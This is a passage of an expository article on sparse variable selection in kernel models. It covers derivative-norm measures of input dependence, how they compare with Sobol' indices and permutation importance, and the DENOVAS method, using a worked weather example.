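# Sparse variable selection in kernel models and what it explains about a predictor

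## Kernel predictors and three meanings of "this input matters"

Sparse variable selection methods for kernel models fit a flexible, nonlinear predictor that relies on only a few of the available inputs. An input, or variable, is one coordinate of the data, such as a patient's age or yesterday's temperature. Kernel models can follow curved relationships whose shape is not known in advance, but in their ordinary form they use every input, and the fitted model does not show which ones matter.

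In *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*, Gregorová (2018) gives several reasons for wanting a predictor with few inputs. Using fewer inputs protects against overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data) and lowers the costs of computing and data collection. She adds that sparse models are easier to interpret and can, "with some caution", help people understand whatever produced the data. That caution deserves more attention than it usually gets, because "this input matters" has at least three meanings, and users can assume a method has established one when it has established another.

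### From similarities to predictions

A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write as

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

The term $\|x - x'\|^2$ adds up the squared differences between the two points over all the inputs, and the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets the distance at which similarity fades. Identical points score 1 and distant points score close to 0. A kernel predictor is then a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training points:

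$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x_i, x).$$

Each kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions. It contains every weighted sum of this form, with any points and weights, and the limits of such sums. The space has a norm that measures a function's size, and for a weighted sum it satisfies $\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that this norm reflects smoothness as well as magnitude, so a function that swings sharply between nearby points has a large norm.

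Kernel ridge regression picks, out of the whole space, the function that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \|f\|^2.$$

The first part is the average squared error on the training outcomes $y_i$. The second part penalizes complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even if the space has infinitely many dimensions, the best function is always a weighted sum of the similarities $k(x_i, \cdot)$ over the $n$ training points. This result is called the representer theorem. To prove it, we split any candidate function into a part built from these similarities and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part equals zero at every training point, so it adds to the norm without reducing the error, and the best function therefore doesn't include it. This leaves only the $n$ weights to find, and they have the closed form $\alpha = (K +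 n\lambda I)^{-1} y$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between training points.

An example with three days of weather is small enough to work by hand. The inputs are the barometer's fall since the day before (in a convenient unit) and the number of letters that came that morning. The outcome is rain in millimetres. With $\gamma = 1$ and $n\lambda = 0.1$, kernel ridge regression gives the last two columns.

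| Day | Barometer fall | Letters | Rain | Coefficient $\alpha_i$ | Fitted rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 | 1.86 |

The fit is close but not exact, because an exact fit would require a larger norm. With ten times the penalty, the fitted values become 0.22, 1.12 and 1.15, and the squared norm drops from 5.44 to 1.92.

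### Why every input stays in

Letters have nothing to do with rain, and the data are consistent with that, though they cover only three days. Days B and C differ only in the number of letters, and equal amounts of rain fell on both. The fitted model's predictions still depend on letters. It predicts 0.07 mm for a day with a steady barometer and no letters, but 0.46 mm for a day with a steady barometer and one letter. For a day with a falling barometer and three letters it predicts only 0.03 mm, because no training day had a similar number of letters and so every similarity is close to zero. The predictions depend on letters because the squared distance inside the kernel counts a difference in letters exactly as it counts a difference in pressure. A heavier penalty does not fix this. With a penalty ten times as large, the gap between the two steady-barometer predictions shrinks from 0.39 mm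 to 0.13 mm.

The coefficients don't help either, because each one corresponds to one of the three days rather than to the barometer or the post.

A linear model, by contrast, has the form $f(x) = \sum_a w_a x_a$, with one weight per input, and an input drops out when its weight is exactly zero. Ordinary least squares rarely produces exact zeros, and neither does ridge regression, which adds the penalty $\lambda \sum_a w_a^2$ to the average squared error. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, does produce them, because it replaces the squares with absolute values, $\lambda \sum_a |w_a|$. On the three days above, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and no constant term, ridge regression gives the barometer a weight of 1.39 and the letters a weight of 0.38, while the lasso gives them weights of 1.85 and exactly 0.

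The two penalties differ in how fast they grow as a weight first moves away from zero. With the barometer's weight at 1.85, adding a little weight to letters would reduce the error at a rate of 0.1 per unit of weight. The lasso penalty grows by 0.2 per unit from the start, so adding that weight would increase the sum of error and penalty. The squared penalty barely grows near zero, so under ridge regression almost any reduction in error justifies a small weight.

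Putting the same absolute-value penalty on the kernel coefficients $\alpha_i$ would set some of them to zero, but each zero would delete a day rather than an input. If day A is deleted, the terms for B and C still measure distance in both inputs, so the forecast still changes with the post. Some well-known methods select training points on purpose. A support vector machine builds its predictor from a limited number of them, called support vectors. The relevance vector machine also prunes training points or other basis functions. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, warns against confusing this pruning with input selection, because it determines which data points to keep but not which inputs matter.

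Sparsity in learned features is a separate kind of sparsity. Any kernel equals an inner product $\langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle$ of transformed data, where the features $\phi(x)$ may be powers of the inputs or products of them, such as the product of barometer fall and letters. Gregorová cites sparse multiple kernel learning and sparse autoencoders as methods that construct and select such features. Removing that product does not remove letters from the predictor if another feature still contains them.

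A general nonlinear function has no single weight for each input that could be zero, so irrelevance needs another definition. Cai calls an input irrelevant when the function is constant in it for all values of the other inputs, which is "a statement about a whole function rather than a single number". One way to recover something like a weight is to use an additive model, which is a sum of one-input functions, but this limits how inputs can interact. *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* (Rosasco, Villa and colleagues, 2018) avoids that restriction by taking the partial derivative, which measures how fast the prediction changes as one input changes, and averaging its square over the data.

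### Three claims about a barometer

Everything so far concerns the fitted formula, but people who ask which inputs matter often want to know about the weather itself. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort such questions by what would make an input irrelevant. This section uses three of their definitions. In each, $X_j$ is the input in question, $X_{-j}$ is all the others, and $Y$ is the outcome.

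- *The model uses the input.* Type a different barometer reading into the formula, leave the other entries alone, and on at least some days the forecast changes. The input is irrelevant in this sense if some function $g$ of the other inputs gives the same output everywhere, $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$.
- *The input helps predict the outcome.* Someone who already knows all the other inputs would know more about the rain on seeing the barometer too. The input is irrelevant if $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$.
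- *The input is a cause.* Changing it in the world would change the outcome. The input is irrelevant if the distribution of $Y$ stays the same whatever value someone forces $X_j$ to take.

The hall barometer matters in the first two senses but not the third, because moving its needle by hand doesn't cause rain. The letters in the three-day fit matter only in the first sense. The model uses them, but they neither help predict rain nor cause it.

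Whether an input helps "given the other inputs" depends on what those other inputs are. If the data also include the official pressure reading from a nearby weather station, the hall barometer may stop helping, although the barometer itself hasn't changed. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. She may ask which markers are associated with the disease, whether she must measure a particular one when she has all the rest, or whether some smaller set could replace it. These questions can have different answers. A marker may track the disease only by duplicating another marker, in which case it isn't needed once the other is measured. An input can also be uninformative alone but useful with another. If an outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, one flip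 gives no information about the outcome, but both together determine it.

A model can also ignore an input that carries information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct an outcome whose average depends on one input and whose spread depends on another. The best possible predictor under squared error ignores the input that controls the spread, because it predicts only the average. The same applies to kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error. For example, if summer cloudbursts and steady winter drizzle produce the same average rainfall, an input that tells them apart is informative, but using it would not reduce the expected squared error.

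A predictor can also use an input that adds nothing to its predictions, as happens when inputs are duplicated. Raskutti and colleagues take two identical inputs and the predictor $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Neither input adds anything once the other is known, yet the formula uses both, since $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$. According to *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022), the lasso assigns all the importance to one of two highly similar inputs, whereas ridge regression divides it equally. A lasso weight of zero therefore shows that the linear model does not use an input, but not whether that input helps predict. Raskutti and colleagues connect the lasso to the second question only when the true relationship is linear and sparse and the inputs meet additional conditions.

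Even when we test whether an input helps by leaving it out and refitting the model, the result depends on which functions the model can express. Suppose the second input is the square of the first, and the outcome equals that square. The second input adds no information to the first, but a linear model still predicts worse without it, because a straight line in the first input cannot fit a parabola. A sufficiently flexible kernel model would predict just as well without it, which is one good reason to do selection with kernels.

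Mistaken causal readings do the most harm. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The model used asthma, and asthma did predict survival, but a hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive. It is also a mistake to conclude that an input is not a cause because the model doesn't need it. If low pressure brought rain only by producing cloud, a model with a complete measurement of the cloud would gain nothing from the pressure reading, even though pressure would still be a cause of rain.

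*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) guards against such slips by using "variable" for the thing in the world and "feature" for the corresponding entry in the model. Changing the feature is different from changing the variable, even when both have the same value.

The claims coincide under certain conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that use and help agree when the outcome is an exact, noise-free function of the inputs, no input is determined by the rest, and some regularity conditions hold. Their proof concerns the function that generates the outcome, so it does not apply to a fitted approximation such as the three-day model. They also show that if an experimenter assigns an input at random, the input has a plain association with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect. Most data sets used with kernel methods have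 noise, overlapping inputs and no random assignment, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Which claim is worth establishing depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They use credit risk and biological discovery as their two cases. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's formula responded to, while a biologist cares about a formula only as a way to learn about the organism.

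### Faithful and transparent

Explanations in this field are often judged by their faithfulness and plausibility, which have fairly standard definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and define plausibility as how convincing people find it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts their definition of faithfulness almost unchanged. For a kernel predictor, faithfulness concerns what the formula computes, so a faithful list of inputs must first of all match the inputs the model uses. "The forecast depends only on the barometer" is a plausible account of the three-day model, but it is unfaithful because the letters affect the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a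 matter of degree, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other.

Transparency concerns the model itself. Lipton describes it as some sense of understanding how the model works, and distinguishes three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, and one example is a proof that training reaches a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three levels but applies algorithmic transparency to the path from input to output instead of to training.

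Kernel ridge regression meets Lipton's algorithmic standard because its solution is unique and has a closed form. Simulatability is harder to achieve. Anyone with a calculator can follow the three-day model, but a predictor trained on 5,000 days generally adds up 5,000 similarities for each forecast. Dropping the letters makes each similarity a little simpler to compute but doesn't reduce the number of similarities.

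## The partial derivative as a measure of dependence

Before a method can drop the letters from the rain forecast, it needs a number for how much the forecast depends on them. Rosasco and colleagues build one from the partial derivative $\partial_a f(x)$, the slope of the prediction in input $a$ alone. The slope differs from point to point, so they average its square over the data and take the root. The result is the derivative norm, which has a population form and a sample form:

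$$\|\partial_a f\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\partial_a f(X)\right)^2\right]}, \qquad \|\partial_a f\|_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\partial_a f(x_i)\right)^2}.$$

The population form averages over the whole distribution of inputs, which nobody knows exactly, so algorithms compute the sample form, which averages over the $n$ training points.

In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_a w_a x_a$, the slope in input $a$ is $w_a$ at every point, so the derivative norm is $|w_a|$. Gregorová, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2018) point out in *Structured nonlinear variable selection* that penalties on linear weights are therefore special cases of penalties on derivative norms. The next section uses this connection.

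A kernel predictor's slopes have a closed form. With the Gaussian kernel,

$$\partial_a f(x) = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(x_{i,a} - x_a)\, k(x_i, x),$$

where $x_{i,a}$ is the value of input $a$ at training point $i$. For the three-day weather model this gives:

| Day | Slope in barometer fall | Slope in letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| C | 0.19 | −0.98 |
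| Derivative norm | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The norm for the letters is surprisingly close to the norm for the barometer, even though the forecasts for days B and C differ by only 0.02 mm. Starting from day B, the forecast rises from 1.84 mm at no letters to 2.11 mm at half a letter, then falls back to 1.86 mm at one letter. The norm squares the slopes, so the rise and fall don't cancel as they would in a plain average. But letters only arrive in whole numbers, so most of this norm comes from a bump between zero and one letter, where no real forecast is made.

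### When a norm of zero means no dependence

If a function does not depend on an input, its slope in that input is zero everywhere, so its derivative norm is zero too. Variable selection relies on the converse, which can fail. Rosasco and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input distributed uniformly over two intervals, $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$. The outcome is $-1$ on the left interval and $1$ on the right, and the best predictor is the matching step function. This function changes only in the gap between the intervals, where there are no data, so its derivative norm is zero even though the input completely determines the outcome.

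They state that the converse holds when $f$ is continuously differentiable and the region containing the data is connected. This is true with one input, but these conditions are not quite enough with two or more. Dwarkesh gives a counterexample in *Analysis-III*, a set of solutions to exercises from Michael Spivak's *Calculus on Manifolds*. In an adapted version, the data form a horseshoe that opens to the right, with a block where $x_1 < 0$ and two arms where $x_1 > 0$, one above the other with a gap between them. Let $f$ be 0 on the block, $x_1^2$ on the upper arm and $-x_1^2$ on the lower arm. Within each part, $f$ does not change with $x_2$, so the norm for $x_2$ is zero. Yet at $x_1 = 1$, $f$ is 1 on the upper arm and $-1$ on the lower arm, so it does depend on $x_2$. This can happen because a vertical line can cross a gap in the horseshoe even though the horseshoe is connected. The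 converse requires that the data leave no gap along any line in the direction of the input, as when they fill a box. Connectedness is enough only if the partial derivatives in all the inputs are zero throughout the region, in which case the function is constant, as *Connectedness and partial differentiation* proves.

Rosasco and colleagues deal with gaps by restricting the functions. Every function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel is analytic, meaning a power series describes it around each point. If an analytic function's slope is zero throughout a small patch, the slope is zero everywhere, so neither the exact step nor the horseshoe function can occur.

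The remedy rules out a norm of exactly zero, but a Gaussian-kernel predictor can come arbitrarily close to a smooth version of the step. One such curve is $\mathrm{erf}(3x)$, an S-shaped function that climbs from nearly $-1$ to nearly $1$ inside the gap. Its derivative norm on the two intervals is about 0.00007, so rounding small norms down to zero would discard the only input that matters. The remedy also requires data that fill some region, however small, which counts and yes/no inputs never do. For example, $\cos(\pi x)$ is analytic and has zero slope at every whole number, but it equals $1$ at even counts and $-1$ at odd ones. The sample norm has the same problem with any input, because it uses the slope only at $n$ isolated points.

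### A good test for zero can be a bad ranking

Suppose the data have no gaps, so that a zero norm does mean no dependence. It is tempting to go further and read a larger norm as more importance. Consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\,\sin(50\,x_2),$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent and uniform on $[-\pi, \pi]$. The slope in $x_1$ is always 1, so its norm is 1. The slope in $x_2$ is $5\cos(50x_2)$, and because a squared cosine averages one half, the norm is $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5. By this measure $x_2$ matters three and a half times as much as $x_1$.

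The variance of the predictions ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. The term $x_1$ contributes $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, and the sine term contributes $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$, so $x_2$ accounts for about 0.15% of the total. Deleting the sine term would change no prediction by more than 0.1, and the predictions range from about $-3.2$ to $3.2$. A user who kept only the input with the larger norm would keep $x_2$ and lose about 99.85% of the variance.

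The two measures part ways because a ripple of height $A$ and frequency $k$ has variance $A^2/2$ but derivative norm $Ak/\sqrt{2}$. Doubling the frequency doubles the norm and leaves the variance alone. (Automatic relevance determination, which learns a separate lengthscale for each input, has a related preference for inputs with nonlinear effects.)

The norm of the partial derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in an input. If both inputs have measurement errors of typical size 0.001, the error in $x_2$ changes the prediction about three and a half times as much as the error in $x_1$. Ranking the inputs by this norm is therefore right for deciding which instrument to improve, but usually wrong for deciding which input to keep.

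### Units

A slope has units, such as millimetres of rain per letter. If the postman counts in dozens and the forecasts stay the same, the slope per dozen is twelve times the slope per letter, and the norm for letters rises from 0.84 to about 10.1, although the importance of letters has not changed. In the sine example, recording $u = 50x_2$ instead of $x_2$ turns the second term into $0.1\sin(u)$ and cuts the norm of its derivative from 3.5 to 0.07, which reverses the ranking.

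Kernel models have a second problem with units, because the kernel's distances also depend on them. If we refit the three-day model with letters counted in dozens and change nothing else, days B and C become almost identical points. The gap between the steady-barometer forecasts for no letters and one letter shrinks from 0.39 mm to 0.005 mm, and the norm is 0.13 per dozen. A change of units therefore alters the fitted function as well as the norm, and a penalty on the norms can keep an input measured in one unit but drop the same input measured in another.

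The usual solution is to standardise each input by dividing it by its standard deviation before fitting. The norm then measures the response per standard deviation, so it no longer matters whether the input is counted in letters or dozens. Other derivative-based scores include a similar correction. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, multiply an average squared slope by the variance of the input and divide by the variance of the output. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also reports a normalised score, for a type of neural network built from splines.

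In the sine example, though, $x_2$ still has the larger norm after standardising. Both inputs have a standard deviation of about 1.81, so both norms grow by the same factor.

More elaborate rescaling can make matters worse. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) takes $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two independent standard normal inputs, each with a derivative norm of 1, and replaces each input by its quantile, a number between 0 and 1. The function gives the same output for each case as before, but both norms become infinite, because near 0 and 1 a small change in the quantile corresponds to a very large change in the original value. Standardisation is therefore a modelling decision, and anyone who reports a list of selected inputs should also report the scaling.

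### The link to shares of variance

The 0.15% in the sine example is a total Sobol' index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For independent inputs it is

$$S_a^{\mathrm{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(f(X) \mid X_{-a}\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}\left(f(X)\right)},$$

the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, once all the other inputs are known. It includes every interaction in which input $a$ takes part, so the total indices of several inputs can add up to more than 1. Changing units, or even replacing an input by its quantile, leaves the index as it was.

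Sobol' indices usually require many evaluations of the model, which is slow when each one takes an hour to simulate. Researchers in sensitivity analysis therefore turned to derivatives to reduce the computation. Their "derivative-based global sensitivity measure" is the squared norm of the derivative. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) combines this measure with Gaussian processes, the probabilistic counterpart of kernel ridge regression.

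Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that the squared norm limits the total index from above. Their proof rests on a Poincaré inequality, which says that a function with small slopes cannot stray far from its own average. For a function $g$ of one input with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(X_a)^2\right] \le C_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[g'(X_a)^2\right],$$

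where the constant $C_a$ depends only on how the input is distributed. To apply it, fix all the other inputs and subtract from $f$ its average over $X_a$. What remains has mean zero and the same slope in $x_a$ as before. The inequality then limits the variance due to $x_a$ at those fixed values. Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by the total variance gives

$$S_a^{\mathrm{tot}} \le C_a\,\frac{\|\partial_a f\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

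The constant is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for an input uniform on an interval $[a,b]$, and $\sigma^2$ for a normal input with variance $\sigma^2$. Measuring the input in dozens instead of single units divides either constant by 144 and multiplies the squared norm of the partial derivative by 144, so their product does not depend on the input's units.

In the sine example, $C_a = (2\pi)^2/\pi^2 = 4$ for both inputs, and the total variance is about 3.295. For $x_1$ the bound is $4 \times 1/3.295 \approx 1.21$, and the true index is 0.9985. For $x_2$ the bound is $4 \times 12.5/3.295 \approx 15.2$, and the true index is 0.0015, so the bound is too high by a factor of 10,000. Both bounds hold, but they are useless as estimates because no index can exceed 1. On this interval, the bound is exact for the slowest ripple, $\sin(x/2)$, and too high by a factor of $(2k)^2$ for a ripple of frequency $k$.

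The bound is useful when the norm is small. Any input of this function with a norm below about 0.20 would be guaranteed to account for less than 5% of the variance, the sort of cut-off Roustant and colleagues suggest for screening. If the constant is moderate, a small norm is therefore good evidence that an input can be dropped. A large norm is only weak evidence for keeping it.

How misleading the ranking gets depends on the function. Sobol’ and Kucherenko built a milder example than the sine, with four independent inputs uniform on $[0,1]$:

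$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right)^5.$$

| Input | Derivative norm | Total Sobol' index | Upper bound on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.10 | 0.289 | 0.354 |
| $x_2$ | 1.81 | 0.289 | 0.938 |
| $x_3$ | 1.00 | 0.237 | 0.288 |
| $x_4$ | 1.00 | 0.237 | 0.288 |

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important by variance, but the squared norm of $x_2$ is larger than those of the other three inputs combined. This is because the fifth power is almost flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends.

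On a standard test function with fifteen normal inputs, by contrast, the same authors found that the bound was within 26% of the true index for every input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) concludes that the two rankings can be similar only for linear and nearly linear models. This is a little too strong, because the rankings agree perfectly for the "g-function", a product of V-shaped terms that Sobol' and Kucherenko also tried. That function is far from linear, but its squared norm is the same multiple of the index for every input. The rankings can disagree when the function oscillates more sharply in some inputs than in others, and a user who doesn't already know the function has no simple way to rule that out.

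### Why gaps in the data break the bound

The Poincaré constant also puts a number on the trouble with separated data. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extend the bound to a wide class of continuous distributions with the constant

$$C_a = 4\left(\sup_x \frac{\min\left(F(x),\,1-F(x)\right)}{\rho(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of data below $x$ and $\rho(x)$ is the density there. The density is in the denominator, so the constant becomes large when a thin stretch has plenty of data on both sides. With a real gap no finite constant works. Roustant and colleagues show this for an input uniform on $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$, using essentially the same step function as Rosasco and colleagues.

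A nearly empty gap causes almost the same problem. Suppose we move 1% of the data in the earlier step example into the gap, spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, and $f$ rises there in a straight line from $-1$ to $1$. (Rounding off the corners would change little.) The slope is 1 for 1% of the data and 0 for the rest, so the norm of the derivative is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If we add an independent second input with variance 1 and a weight of 0.2, its norm is 0.2, twice that of the first input, but the first input accounts for 96% of the predictor's variance. The Poincaré constant of the first input is at least 99, whereas a uniform input with the same variance would have a constant of about 2.8.

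*Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) derives a lower limit on the constant for data in two normally distributed clusters, and this limit grows exponentially with the squared distance between the clusters. Clustered inputs are common, such as when a measurement differs between two species or two machines. A small derivative norm is much weaker evidence of irrelevance for such inputs than it looks. The bound as stated also assumes independent inputs.

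### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a popular alternative that doesn't use slopes. It shuffles the values of one input among the data points, leaves the other inputs in place, and records how much the model's error increases. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for squared error, independent inputs and a model that predicts perfectly, this increase equals twice the variance in the numerator of the total Sobol' index. If the sine function is both the true function and the model, the importance is about 6.58 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$, which is the ranking most people would want. Permutation importance also detects the dependence in the step function on two intervals, where half of the shuffled points land on the wrong side and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2.

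Permutation importance has a weakness when inputs depend on each other. Shuffling ages but not employment status can label young children as retired, and the measured error then depends on how the model extrapolates to impossible cases. Shuffling an input only among data points with similar values for the other inputs can reduce this problem. But if two inputs are near-duplicates, this restricted shuffle barely changes anything, so both appear unimportant. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats this as an underestimate, but the low scores are appropriate if the question is what each input adds once the others are known, since a duplicate adds nothing. Random-forest software has offered several versions of permutation importance, and *MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that they rank inputs by different criteria.

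The derivative norm never requires evaluating the model at distant, impossible inputs, which is an advantage when the inputs are dependent. However, it still depends on behaviour that the data do not determine. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the predictors $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ agree on every data point, but the first has derivative norms of 0.5 and 0.5 and the second has norms of 10 and 9. They fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

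## The derivative penalty and how a sparse predictor is computed

When two inputs are always equal, no amount of data can decide between $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ and $10x_1-9x_2$. A penalty on the derivative norms can, because they add up to 1 for the first predictor and 19 for the second. Rosasco, Santoro and colleagues (2010), in *A Regularization Approach to Nonlinear Variable Selection*, introduced a kernel method built on such a penalty. The full version followed in 2013 under the name DENOVAS. It picks the function that minimises

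$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \tau\left(2\sum_{a=1}^{d}\|\partial_a f\|_n + \nu\|f\|^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. The first term is the average squared error and the last is the squared RKHS norm, both familiar from kernel ridge regression. The new term is the sum of the derivative norms, one per input. The user sets $\tau$, the strength of the whole penalty, and $\nu$, the weight of the RKHS norm within it. (The 2 only simplifies later algebra, and one version of the paper omits it from this formula.)

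With a linear kernel, the derivative norms are the absolute weights and $\|f\|^2$ is the sum of their squares, so DENOVAS becomes the lasso with a ridge penalty added. On the three weather days, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the barometer gets a weight of 1.82 and the letters get exactly 0. Raising $\nu$ to 1 changes the weights to 1.56 and 0.11. The stronger ridge term shrinks the barometer's weight so much that the letters get a small weight to make up part of the difference.

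The weight $\nu$ must also be positive. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct training points, some function fits every outcome exactly and has zero partial derivatives at every training point. Without the RKHS norm, the objective could therefore reach zero while the function still varied with every input between those points. Any positive $\nu$ guarantees exactly one minimiser.

### One square root per input

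The sum of derivative norms treats all the slopes of one input as a block. Two inputs and two training points give four slopes. The table compares four penalties on three arrangements of these slopes, with two equal to 1 and two equal to 0.

| Slopes in input 1 | Slopes in input 2 | Sum of derivative norms | Absolute slopes, averaged over points | Squared gradient, averaged | Gradient length, averaged |
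|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

In the first row, each input has a derivative norm of $\sqrt{(1^2+0^2)/2} \approx 0.71$, so the sum is 1.41. In the second row, the norms are 1 and 0, so the sum is 1. The sum of derivative norms is the only measure that is lowest in the second row, where input 2 drops out.

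Rosasco and colleagues present the other three penalties as contrasts. Penalising absolute slopes produces zeros, but each zero applies to one input at one point, so a predictor could be flat in letters on day A and steep in letters on day B. The average gradient length is lowest when both slopes fall on the same point, so penalising it suits functions that change abruptly in a few places but does nothing to remove an input.

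Penalizing the squared gradient is the counterpart of ridge regression, and it fails to select variables for the same reason, which is that squaring makes the penalty on small values very small. Raising an unused input's derivative norm from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum of norms but only 0.0001 to the sum of squared norms. The squared penalty therefore makes the fitted function smoother but keeps all its inputs.

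### From a space of functions to a list of numbers

The objective covers a space of functions that may have infinitely many dimensions, and it involves slopes as well as values. It becomes computable because both are inner products in the RKHS. For values this is the space's defining property, $f(x) = \langle f, k_x\rangle$, where $k_x$ is the similarity function $k(x,\cdot)$. For slopes, let $e_a$ be a step of one unit in input $a$. Then

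$$\frac{f(x+he_a)-f(x)}{h} = \left\langle f,\ \frac{k_{x+he_a}-k_x}{h}\right\rangle.$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope $\partial_a f(x)$. Ding-Xuan Zhou proved in 2008 that if the kernel is twice continuously differentiable, the function on the right approaches a limit that is also in the RKHS. Writing that limit as $(\partial_a k)_x$, we get $\partial_a f(x) = \langle f, (\partial_a k)_x\rangle$.

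For the Gaussian kernel, the derivative function at training point $x_i$ is

$$(\partial_a k)_{x_i}(x) = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,(x_a - x_{i,a})\,k(x_i,x).$$

It is zero at $x_i$, positive on one side and negative on the other. Adding it to a predictor changes the predictor's slope along input $a$ at $x_i$ without changing its value there.

The earlier proof of the representer theorem carries over once the $nd$ derivative functions join the $n$ similarity functions. Anything orthogonal to all of them now has slope zero as well as value zero at every training point, so it changes neither the error nor the derivative norms. The minimiser therefore has the form

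$$f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\beta_{ai}\,(\partial_a k)_{x_i}(x),$$

with $n + nd$ coefficients. For the three-day weather model that means nine instead of three. A rough count of equations shows why the extra ones are needed. Making the predictor flat in letters at all $n$ points imposes $n$ conditions, and the similarity functions alone offer only $n$ coefficients, which would leave little or no freedom to fit the outcomes.

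Unlike in the lasso, the coefficients $\beta_{ai}$ of a dropped input are usually not zero. Every similarity $k(x_i, x)$ still measures distance in letters and so contributes a slope in letters, which the derivative functions have to cancel. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that, at the minimiser, the $n$ coefficients of each kept input have a root mean square of exactly $1/\nu$, while those of a dropped input have a root mean square of at most $1/\nu$. Looking for zeros among the coefficients could therefore lead someone to conclude that the model had dropped nothing, and ranking the kept inputs by the size of their coefficients would leave them all tied.

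### The two loops of DENOVAS

A norm has a corner at zero, like the absolute value, and this corner makes exact zeros possible. It also rules out ordinary gradient descent, which needs a slope everywhere. DENOVAS instead uses a proximal method, which alternates between two moves. It first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, the squared error and the RKHS norm, and arrives at some function $g$. It then replaces $g$ with the solution of

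$$\min_h\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\|\partial_a h\|_n + \frac12\|h-g\|^2,$$

where $1/\sigma$ sets the length of the step. The solution is a function close to $g$ with smaller derivative norms.

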